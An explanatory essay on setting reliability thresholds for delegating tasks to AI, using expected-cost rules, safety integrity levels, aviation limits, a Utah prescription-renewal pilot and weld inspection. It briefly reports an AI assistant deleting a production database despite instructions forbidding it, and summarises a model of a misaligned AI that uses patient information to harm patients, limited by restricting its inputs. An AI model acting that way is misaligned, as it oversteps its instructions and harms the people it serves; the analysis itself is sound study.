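# How much reliability to require before delegating a task to an AI system

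## Delegation, failure and stakes

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting its output take effect, as when an email goes out, code runs or a pharmacy fills a prescription. Every AI system sometimes fails, so whoever delegates has to decide how rare failures must be. Most people agree that this depends on the stakes, meaning how bad a failure would be, for whom, and whether anyone can undo it. A garbled meeting summary wastes a minute, while a wrongly renewed prescription can put a patient in hospital. Decision theorists, safety engineers, lawyers, road-safety researchers, medical regulators and ethicists have all proposed ways to set the required reliability, many of them for older machines, but they disagree about what to measure and what threshold to require.

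### Approval before and after the fact

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that hand over a task along with authority, responsibility and accountability for it. Of these, authority bears most directly on reliability. A system that sends replies has much more authority than one that drafts them for someone to read, and its mistakes go out before anyone sees them. Both arrangements are delegation, but the same failure rate has different consequences in each.

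A pilot in Utah uses both on a single task. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and the state has eased some of its professional rules for the trial. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the prescription goes out. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

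The move from the first phase to the second changes more than the physicians' workload. For the first 250 patients, a dangerous renewal gets as far as the pharmacy only if the AI and the physician both miss the danger. After that the AI's miss is enough, and the last person in the way is the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. Review after the fact still has its uses, since it can bring a pattern of errors to light and let the company correct the system. It comes too late for a patient who has already taken the drug. (Autonomy levels, which grade how much a system does without a person, divide this ground more finely.)

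Utah's pilot program for AI prescription refills remained in dispute even though a person was in charge of approval. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for its immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's work.

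### Failures, demands and rates

The safety-engineering glossary *Definitions and Terminology* defines a failure as an event or state in which a system does not perform its required or expected function. A dangerous failure substantially raises the risk of continuing to operate. If the renewal system goes offline for an hour, it has failed, and some patients have to wait. If it renews a blood thinner for someone who has just started a second drug that interacts with it, the failure is dangerous. Anyone who quotes a failure rate has to say which kind of failure it counts.

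Anyone who quotes a failure rate also has to say what they divided the number of failures by. It could be the number of demands, which are occasions when the system has to act correctly, or the hours of operation. The definitions volume of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a standard known as IEC 61508, has a measure for each: the probability of dangerous failure on demand, and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers quote the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that has to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

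Other units of reliability suit other tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a rate per flight for flight controls, because a safety-related failure is most likely at take-off and landing. They also list the probability of completing a whole mission without failure, which suits an AI agent that works through a long task. If the agent fails on 1% of its steps, and the failures are independent, it completes 100 steps without a failure only about 37% of the time. Its failure rate is then 1% if each step counts as a demand, but about 63% if the whole task does.

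The volume of use also matters. Critical systems on civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, even under this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* as the probability of performing as required over a stated interval, "under given conditions". A system's reliability can therefore vary with the conditions. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. By the same reasoning, a renewal system with an excellent record among 40-year-olds on one drug has no established reliability for 80-year-olds on nine drugs.

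### Severity and risk

A failure rate leaves out how bad the failures are. Severity is the amount of harm, in whatever units people have agreed on: deaths, injuries, the cost of replacing what broke. Risk puts the two together. *Definitions and Terminology* traces the basic definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, for whom risk was the expected value of a loss. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, and add up the results:

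risk = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and hᵢ is its harm.

Suppose two software agents each complete 990 of 1,000 tasks, so both are 99% accurate. The first agent's ten failures are all formatting slips that cost $10 each to fix. The second agent makes nine such slips and, on one task, deletes a customer database, which costs $200,000. Averaged over all 1,000 tasks, the first agent's failures cost 10 cents per task and the second's cost $200.09. These numbers are invented, but a similar accident has happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

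Adding up harms is difficult because it requires a common unit. Property damage is already measured in dollars, but deaths and lost ecosystems are not. *Definitions and Terminology* allows risk to be left as a list with a separate entry for each type of harm. It also allows for harms that people can only rank, which have no numerical severity to multiply by a probability.

Averages can also make a rare disaster look like a small, steady expense. The second agent's average was $200 a task, but none of its tasks actually cost $200. An organisation that could absorb a thousand losses of $200 might not survive a single loss of $200,000.

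The sum also leaves out who bears the harm. A dollar the clinic saves cancels out a dollar's worth of injury to a patient, and positions on delegation differ on whether that is acceptable.

The harm term partly accounts for reversibility, since an error that someone can reverse usually does less harm. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate property of the task. They want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than for only drafting the email or flagging the database entry.

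### The renewal case

An invented case, similar to the Utah pilot, allows a like-for-like comparison of the rules. A clinic network receives requests to renew prescriptions. Most are routine, but a few are hazardous, perhaps because the patient's kidneys have got worse or another doctor has added a drug, and those should go to a doctor. All the numbers are made up, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

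| Input | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Renewal requests per year | 100,000 |
| Hazardous requests among them | 1,000 |
| Chance that a missed hazardous request causes serious harm | 1 in 20 |
| Value of one serious harm | $1 million |
| Share of hazardous requests that human reviewers miss | 2% |
| Cost of human review | $12 per request |
| Cost of the AI | $1 per request |

The table omits the AI's miss rate because it is unknown. Most of the positions are views about how high a miss rate is acceptable, or about what the clinic must know before relying on the AI.

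In this case a demand is a hazardous request, and a failure is a miss, meaning that the request goes through as routine and no doctor sees it. On average, one miss in 20 leads to a serious harm, valued at $1 million, so the expected harm per miss is $50,000. The human reviewers miss 20 hazardous requests a year, so the risk under the present arrangement is $1 million a year.

Those 20 misses are 2% of the hazardous requests, 0.02% of all requests, and about 0.0023 per hour if the service runs around the clock. A vendor with the same record could truthfully advertise any of these figures. A screen that receives 1,000 hazardous requests a year is a high-demand system under HSE's division, so engineers would normally quote the hourly figure. The percentage of hazardous requests missed is the easiest figure to read when comparing the AI with the reviewers.

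Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. A program that approved every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time, but it would miss all 1,000 hazardous requests and, on these numbers, cause 50 serious harms a year.

For simplicity, the case leaves out safe requests that the AI wrongly sends to a doctor, which may be common in practice. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious. If that share applies to all of the remaining 28%, nearly 9% of requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. At $12 a review, the same rate would cost the invented clinic network about $104,000 a year, roughly doubling the AI's running cost of $100,000. This is still small compared with the $1 million of risk that the human reviewers already leave.

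The Utah results also show that an agreement rate can be far from a failure rate. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information, and in most of those cases a second physician disagreed with the request, so the 9% doesn't measure dangerous renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

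The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with a status update from about three months into the pilot, gives a more useful measure. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its system and the physicians by medical risk, and the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades only rank the harms, so they can't be used directly in de Moivre's sum, but they do distinguish a minor disagreement over paperwork from a dangerous dose.

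### Where a threshold can sit

A threshold is the level that some stated quantity must reach before anyone delegates. Proposals differ first of all in the quantity they choose, and there are six main candidates:

- Total cost. The clinic network adds running costs to expected harm, with the AI and without it, and takes the cheaper option.
- The failure rate. The network sets a ceiling on misses, per demand or per hour, and the ceiling gets lower as the harm from a miss gets worse.
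- Residual risk, which is the harm still to be expected once precautions are in place. The network goes on adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- Performance relative to people. The reviewers' 2% is the human baseline, and the AI has to match it or beat it by some margin.
- Evidence. A regulator sorts products into risk classes and asks for more testing and oversight in the higher ones, so two systems with the same claimed miss rate can face very different demands for proof.
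- Authority granted. The AI starts with little power to act alone, and the network extends that power as results come in.

A seventh position uses no such quantity. Its defenders hold that some tasks should stay with people however well a machine performs them.

These rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. An AI that missed slightly more of the hazardous requests than the reviewers do would fail the comparison with people, but it could still pass the total-cost test because it saves $11 per request.

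Real arrangements often mix the quantities and can omit the required levels. The Utah agreement widens the AI's authority after a set amount of evidence (250 patients with review beforehand and 1,000 with review afterwards). For the first phase, it names three benchmarks but sets no required level for any of them: the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy.

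## Compare expected costs

A decision theorist would tell the clinic network to estimate the average cost of each arrangement, counting harm to patients as a cost, and to pick the one with the lowest. On this view, no failure rate is acceptable or unacceptable in itself. An AI that fails one time in five can be worth using if its successes are valuable and its failures minor, and one that fails one time in 10,000 may not be.

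The best argument for the expected-cost rule is that it counts the losses from refusing to delegate. A clinic that rejects a reliable system keeps paying for unnecessary reviews, and if the system is better than its reviewers, some patients suffer avoidable harm. A fixed standard such as 99.9% ignores those losses, so it will be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. Over many decisions, someone who follows the rule will, on average, have the lowest total of harm and expense, based on how they value the harms.

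### The break-even probability

The simplest case is a task that will go undone unless the AI does it. Let G be the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure, both compared with doing nothing, and let p be the probability of success. The expected gain from delegating is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose an AI agent could fix a minor software bug, and a good fix is worth $100. If a bad fix costs $900, L is 9G and the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time. If a bad fix would take down the company's payment system at a cost of $99,900, L is 999G and the agent has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, and when the loss is much larger than the gain, a tenfold increase in the loss cuts the tolerable failure rate to about a tenth.

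Engineers and doctors reached this rule separately. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition machines that could refuse to classify an item and leave it for someone else. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as refusing when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of refusing. If refusing costs r and an error costs e, the machine should answer when p is above 1 − r/e. This is the same formula, because a correct answer saves r and a wrong one loses e − r.

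The medical version applies when a doctor is unsure of a diagnosis, such as whether a sore throat is a streptococcal infection. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same as L/(G + L), with H as the loss and B as the gain. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%, so weak evidence of disease can be enough to justify treatment.

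*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, applies the rule to language models. It proposes test instructions that tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so L is 9G.

Applying the rule to each case separately is usually better than applying it once to a whole system. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested this on a public set of 47,837 IT help desk requests, which software had to sort into eight categories. A correct routing cost nothing, human sorting cost one unit and a wrong routing cost five, so the break-even probability of a correct routing was 80%. A simple statistical classifier was right 85% of the time, so letting it route every ticket cost 0.76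 units per ticket, compared with 1 for human sorting. When the classifier passed its least certain tickets to a person, the cost fell to 0.47 units per ticket and wrong routings fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of tickets.

Case-by-case delegation depends on knowing p for each case, and a model's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of p. In one of Gupta's set-ups, GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. Anyone who believed those scores would have let the model route every ticket, at a cost of about 2.7 units each, nearly three times the cost of human sorting. After Gupta corrected the scores against known answers, the 80% rule sent every ticket to a person in seven of the eight language-model set-ups. The models had seen few or no examples and no definitions of the categories, so these results are better evidence that confidence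 scores can mislead than of what current models can do.

Training can help models follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to do this using the same penalty of t/(1 − t), rescaled to keep training stable. With a 90% target, their smaller model declined about half the questions and got about 81% of the rest right, so it responded to the target but didn't reach it. A larger model came within a fraction of a percentage point of its targets, on average, with all the test questions pooled, but it fell short by an average of 37 points on one set of hard factual questions.

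### When a person would do the task anyway

Most tasks people consider delegating are already done by someone, so the AI's costs have to be compared with that person's. In the renewal case, human review costs the clinic network $1.2 million a year, and the reviewers' misses add $1 million of expected harm, for a total of $2.2 million. The AI costs $100,000 to run, plus expected harm of $50 million times its miss rate. The two totals are equal when the AI misses 4.2% of hazardous requests, more than twice the reviewers' 2%.

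In general, the highest acceptable miss rate is

human miss rate + s / (qD)

where s is the saving per request, q the share of requests that are hazardous and D the expected harm per miss. Here that is 2% plus $11/(0.01 × $50,000), or 2% plus 2.2%. An AI at the limit would miss 22 more hazardous requests a year than the reviewers do and cause 1.1 more serious harms, worth $1.1 million, which is exactly what it saves.

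The limit changes with the value of a serious harm:

| Value of one serious harm | Highest acceptable AI miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 24% |
| $1 million | 4.2% |
| $10 million | 2.2% |
| $100 million | 2.02% |

Higher stakes push the limit on the AI's miss rate down towards the reviewers' 2% but never below it, because the reviewers miss things too. Valuing a serious harm at ten times as much makes every miss cost ten times as much, whether the AI or a reviewer makes it. The $11 saving doesn't change, and it is the only reason to accept a higher miss rate from the AI than from the reviewers. If the AI cost $17 a request, $5 more than human review, its limit would start at 1%, and higher stakes would raise it towards 2%.

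In the simple rule, the alternative to delegating was doing nothing, which harmed nobody, so a large enough loss could push the required success rate arbitrarily close to 100%. That still applies to tasks that can safely go undone, but prescription renewals can't. The 2% human miss rate is also a choice, because a network with several kinds of reviewer has several miss rates to pick from.

### Inspecting welds

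Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, carried out this kind of comparison on a real image classifier. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British standard for safety risks.) Builders of pipelines and pressure vessels X-ray their welds, and an inspector looks at the images for defects. The researchers compared three strategies:

- An inspector examines every image, at £350 each, and never makes a mistake.
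- The classifier examines every image, and the builder repairs whatever it flags.
- In a hybrid, the classifier goes first, and the inspector checks only the welds it flags for cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach all the way through the joint), the two most serious defects.

Repairs cost £500 for porosity (gas bubbles), £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. The researchers assumed that leaving a lack of penetration unrepaired would cost about £97,500 on average, because it would usually cause a failure costing around £50,000 but about a quarter of the time a much more expensive one. They assumed that an unrepaired crack would cost half as much, and unrepaired porosity a tenth as much.

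They then ran the classifier on 246 test images. It passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, along with 7 of 45 porous ones and none of the 60 with lack of penetration. Combining these results with the costs gave an expected cost per weld:

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | £350 | £92.55 | £43.82 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,155.79 | £3,440.96 |
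| Porosity | £850 | £2,424.17 | £2,282.77 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,501.77 | £4,825.18 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector for defective ones, so the choice depends on how many welds are sound. Compared with the inspector, the hybrid saves £306.18 on each sound weld and, if the three defects are equally common, loses an average of £1,666.30 on each defective one. The hybrid is cheaper on average when the probability that a weld is sound exceeds L/(G + L). This is 1,666.30/(306.18 + 1,666.30), or 84.5%, the switching point that Di Francesco and colleagues report. The same classifier can thus be worth using at a builder with good welders but not at one with bad welders. At this mix of defects, full automation is never the cheapest option.

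In the hybrid, the human inspector sees only flagged welds, and so can catch false alarms but not cracked welds that the classifier passes as sound.

Two of the assumptions put the classifier at a disadvantage. The calculation assumes that inspectors make no mistakes, though the researchers acknowledge that they do, and it counts the full cost of a failure for every missed defect, as if all of them would eventually fail. More realistic figures for either would lower the 84.5%.

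The last row of the table depends heavily on the estimate of how often the classifier misses lack of penetration. It caught all 60 welds with that defect, but 60 images can't rule out an occasional miss. The researchers' statistical method starts by counting each of the four possible answers as if it had already occurred once, so the average estimate of the miss rate is 1 in 64. At £97,500 a failure, that adds about £1,520 per weld, which is more than the gap between the hybrid and the inspector.

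Di Francesco and colleagues' figures imply that full automation would have a lower expected cost than the inspector for welds with lack of penetration if the true miss rate were below roughly 0.4%. Further testing could settle whether it is. The value of that information is the expected cost of the best choice today minus the expected cost of choosing after seeing the new results. The researchers calculate that settling the question completely would be worth up to £5,107 for every 100 welds with this defect, so any test that costs more isn't worth buying. For sound welds they put the value at zero, because no plausible result would change which strategy is cheapest.

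### Uncertain failure rates

The weld calculation used the average of the possible miss rates. For a single decision, only the average matters if costs are linear, meaning that the seventieth miss does as much harm as the first. For example, two AI systems might be available in the renewal case. Long testing has shown that system A misses 4% of hazardous requests. System B is new, and the clinic network thinks it equally likely that B misses 1% or 7%. Both have an expected cost of $2.1 million a year, just under the reviewers' $2.2 million, so the rule accepts both.

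Health economists have defended this conclusion for decades. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that tests of statistical significance should have no role in deciding which treatments to adopt, and *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* likewise bases the choice on average net benefit alone. *Decision curve analysis*, on judging medical prediction models, warns that demanding significance could require samples in the millions and would keep useful models from patients in the meantime. The paper favors adopting the option with the better central estimate and using the uncertainty to decide what to study next.

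A and B are no longer equivalent once the network can learn more and change its decision. If it could find out B's true miss rate, it would keep B if the rate were 1%, at a cost of $600,000 a year, and go back to the reviewers if it were 7%. The average cost of those two outcomes is $1.4 million a year, so the information is worth $700,000 a year, whereas the same information about A is worth nothing.

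Learning can even justify trying a system that fails the simple test. If B's possible miss rates were 1% and 9%, its expected cost would be $2.6 million, $400,000 more than the reviewers. But if a year of use revealed the true rate, each later year would cost $800,000 less on average than staying with the reviewers. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) makes a similar argument for whole economies. If people discover AI's harms only by using it, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it. The clinic network, however, could learn most of the same things with less risk by running B for a year while its reviewers still check every request, as in the first phase of the Utah pilot. That would add only the $100,000 that B costs to run.

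When a decision-maker can gather more information before choosing, there are two thresholds instead of one. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, testing is worthwhile. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* reports that economists have found the same pattern in technology adoption, where the best policy is to adopt above the upper threshold, reject below the lower one and gather information in between.

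Decisions that are hard to reverse should meet a higher standard. If the clinic network dismisses its reviewers and can't hire them back, it loses the chance to act on what it learns later. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on tasks that are hard to hand to AI, traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value that a one-off calculation leaves out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI while it is still improving quickly. They should generally want more than a positive expected value before making an investment they can't recover, but a pilot can be worthwhile because it teaches them things they wouldn't learn by waiting. Waiting can also do harm. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* points out that when a decision on a new medical treatment is delayed,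 patients get the worse treatment while the data come in.

All these refinements still calculate expected costs, but they include future decisions. Ambiguity is a deeper problem. The network gave even odds to B's two possible miss rates, but it may have no basis for any odds, in which case it can't calculate an expected cost. People who are averse to ambiguity give extra weight to the bad possibility. A rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 makes this explicit by putting a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best. The original system B costs $3.6 million if its miss rate is 7% and $600,000 if it is 1%. Under this rule, the network should delegate only if η is below about 53%.

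### An AI that may be misaligned

In *Friend or Foe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern University apply Hurwicz's rule to a harder kind of uncertainty. They model a designer who delegates decisions to an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that its goals may conflict with the designer's. Ordinary errors aren't aimed at particular patients, but a misaligned system could use what it knows about patients to pick out the ones it would hurt most, so more information makes it more dangerous.

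In the model, the AI chooses which patients get a treatment. A treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each age group, but not whether the AI's goal is to help patients. The designer can fix the share of each group that gets treated and limit how much the AI's inputs reveal about who would benefit.

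Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a group of patients aged 18–39, of whom 4 in 9 would benefit from treatment. Suppose an AI with unlimited information treats 4 in 9 of the group. It scores 4/9 per person if it is aligned and picks exactly the patients who benefit, but −4/9 if it is misaligned and picks only patients whom the treatment harms. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the combined score is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

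The designer can do even better by restricting the inputs so that the AI can never single out patients with less than a 1 in 3 chance of benefiting, and by letting it treat only 1 in 6 patients. The best case is then 1/6, the worst is −1/18, and the combined score is +1/36. The input restriction is designed to let the AI identify patients who will certainly benefit but not those who will certainly be harmed. For a group that mostly benefits from the treatment, the best limits are reversed.

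Capping the number of treatments isn't enough. With unrestricted inputs, every unit of gain in the best case adds a unit of loss in the worst case, whatever share of treatments the designer allows. Fudenberg and Liang also find that as designers become more cautious, they should withdraw the AI first from the groups whose success rate is furthest from the break-even point, because the AI has less to add where the designer already has a good idea of what to do. The break-even point is L/(G + L), which is one half when gains and losses are equal. In their example, the success rate is 1 in 10 for patients over 75 and 7 in 10 for those aged 40–75, and the designer should withdraw the AI from the oldest group first and the youngest last.

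The model is deliberately simple. The AI is either wholly aligned with the designer or wholly opposed, there is only one round of decisions, and the designer can choose inputs with known limits on what they reveal, which is a strong assumption for free-text medical notes. Still, the model describes a case where an average failure rate is the wrong requirement, because the designer has no probability for the AI being aligned and the damage depends on what the AI can see and how much it can do.

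### The price of harm

Every limit in the renewal case depends on the cost assigned to serious harm, and many people doubt that anyone can set that figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to base penalties on real-world harms, because these vary with the problem, the application and the users. It instead proposes stated thresholds, which may be somewhat arbitrary.

Defenders reply that organizations put a price on harm through their choices, even when they refuse to state one. A clinic network that keeps its reviewers when it could use an AI with a 4% miss rate pays $1.1 million a year to prevent one serious harm, so it has implicitly valued that harm at $1.1 million or more. A rough price may also be enough. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the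 same. For example, an AI that misses 1.5% of hazardous requests and costs less than the reviewers is the better choice at every price in the table above.

Doctors don't seem to follow the rule very closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do. They suggest that people don't always maximise expected value, that analysts sometimes apply the model to the wrong kind of case, and that patients may weigh the harms of treatment differently from the harms of disease. The rule can easily include different weights. For example, if a loss counts double, the 90% requirement rises to about 95%.

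I think the harder objection is about who pays.

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of about $500,000 and estimate that roughly one error in 1,500 leads to a payout, so each error costs $333. This figure measures the cost to the organisation that deploys the AI and leaves out most of the harm to the patient. If the clinic network used $333 as the cost of a missed hazardous request, the cheapest choice would be a $1 program that approved everything. By that calculation, the program would save the network more than $750,000 a year despite the 50 serious harms.

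The usual remedy is to make deployers pay for the harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that companies adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. But *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues that taxing the harm isn't enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each of them expects. It proposes that the regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a restricted trial, then use the results to release or withdraw it.

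Pricing the harm in full doesn't settle whether the 4.2% limit is fair, because the clinic network keeps the savings while its patients suffer the extra harm. The network could compensate injured patients or give their injuries extra weight, as British safety law does by requiring precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Counting each harm double lowers the limit to 3.1%. No weight can lower it below the reviewers' 2%, so anyone who thinks 20 missed hazards a year is already too many needs a different rule.

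## Set a maximum failure rate by severity

In functional safety, the branch of engineering behind emergency shutdown systems and railway signalling, engineers decide how often a given harm may happen, then work out how rarely the protective equipment must fail to keep it that rare. The worse the harm, the lower the permitted failure rate. The calculation doesn't account for what a less reliable system would save or how well people do the job now, so it can require better performance than people achieve, with a permitted failure rate far below the reviewers' 2%.

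### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The engineers estimate how often the harm would happen with no protection and set a frequency they can tolerate. The protective system, which they call a safety function, has to close the gap:

permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency of harm / frequency without protection

Suppose rising pressure would burst a chemical reactor and kill a worker once every ten years if nothing stopped it. If the operator will tolerate one such death in 20,000 years, an automatic shutdown may fail 1 in 2,000 times it is needed. If a mechanical relief valve would prevent nine out of ten bursts by itself, the shutdown may fail 1 in 200 times.

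The more severe an accident is, the lower its tolerable frequency. In an example that accompanies IEC 61508, an accident that kills several people is unacceptable if it happens more than once in 100,000 years. The limit is once in 10,000 years for a single death and once in 1,000 years for major injuries. In a middle range below these limits, the cost of further precautions matters.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, by how rarely they must fail dangerously:

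| Level | Acts once a year or less: failures per demand | Acts more often or continuously: failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

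The reactor's shutdown system would need SIL 3 without the relief valve and SIL 2 with it. If even SIL 4 would not reduce the risk enough, engineers have to add another kind of protection.

The two columns match for a function that has to act about once a year. A year is roughly 10,000 hours, so failing on 1 in 100 yearly demands means about one failure per million hours. If the function has to act more often, the same failure rate per demand produces more failures per hour, and the columns no longer match.

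### One catastrophe per billion hours

Civil aviation uses the same method with a much lower limit. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training provider, the European standards for large aeroplanes limit each type of catastrophic failure to an average of one per billion flight hours. Less severe failures can be more frequent.

The limit of one failure per billion hours, or 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft, follows from a fairly ordinary accident rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of that allowance, or one per billion hours.

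This limit is reasonable because the fleet is so large. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,300 hours a year log about 100 million hours in 30 years. If each failure condition occurs at the limit rate, any one of them has about a one in ten chance of causing an accident in that time, and all 100 together would cause about ten accidents on average. A limit ten times looser would allow about 100.

Regulators don't rely on the failure rate alone. Sassofia explains that designers must assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however unlikely. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the probability calculation because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. The agency instead accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations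 for this equipment.

### A limit for the renewal case

With no checks, the hazardous requests would cause 50 serious harms a year. Suppose the clinic network will tolerate 0.1 a year, or one per decade. It could set that limit as aviation does, by allowing one serious harm a year across all its automated services and dividing that allowance equally among ten services. The permitted miss rate is then 0.1/50, or 0.2%, which is two misses a year. That rate is a tenth of the reviewers' miss rate and about a twentieth of the 4.2% limit from the expected-cost rule.

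A miss rate of 0.2%, which a vendor might advertise as SIL 2, falls in that band only for functions that act once a year or less. This one has to act 1,000 times a year, so it would miss two hazardous requests a year. That is about 2.3 misses per 10,000 hours, or 23 times the maximum even for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1, the AI could miss no more than one hazardous request about every 11 years, which would mean about one expected serious harm across the network every 230 years.

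Using the SIL label here is therefore likely to mislead people. To a safety engineer, "SIL 2" would mean a failure rate more than 200 times lower than this AI's. Requiring SIL 1 would also be a mistake, since it is 23 times stricter than the network's own target. Most of that difference exists because the hourly bands include every dangerous failure, while only one miss in 20 causes serious harm here. A SIL also applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the final action, so an AI model alone can't have one. The network can use the method without the label by stating its limit as 0.2% of hazardous requests.

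The limit also depends on whose harms the target covers. If 500 similar networks bought the same AI and each met its own target, the product would cause 50 serious harms a year, as many as one network would suffer with no checks. A regulator who wanted no more than one a year across all 500 networks would have to set the limit at 0.004%. Aviation's target accounts for this by covering the whole fleet.

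A fixed limit can also leave patients worse off by making the network reject an AI that is safer than its reviewers. An AI that missed 0.5% of hazardous requests would exceed the 0.2% limit, even though it would cause one serious harm every four years while the reviewers cause one a year.

A defender of the ceiling would reply that the reviewers fail the test too, and that the network should add protection until the whole system passes. If the AI and the reviewers both screened every request, and either could send it to a doctor, an AI that missed 10% would be enough. Together they would miss 10% of the reviewers' 2%, or 0.2%, provided that their misses were independent. This would cost $1.4 million a year, including expected harm, compared with $2.2 million for the reviewers alone.

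### Faults that don't have a rate

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can watch a large batch of valves, count how many stick, and predict how often valves in the next batch will stick.

Design faults are harder to express as a rate. IEC 61508 calls a failure systematic if it follows deterministically from some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. Software doesn't wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. A bug is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs trigger it.

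*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535. The program works every time until the counter reaches its maximum and wraps round to zero, then gives a wrong answer. Someone who had watched 65,535 successes in a row would be very confident in the program just before it failed.

The opposing view is that software failures can be treated as random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a bug will turn up. Standards differ on this. Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns that developing software to a particular level doesn't imply any failure rate. (Even those who accept the statistics face the problem of how much testing very low rates require.)

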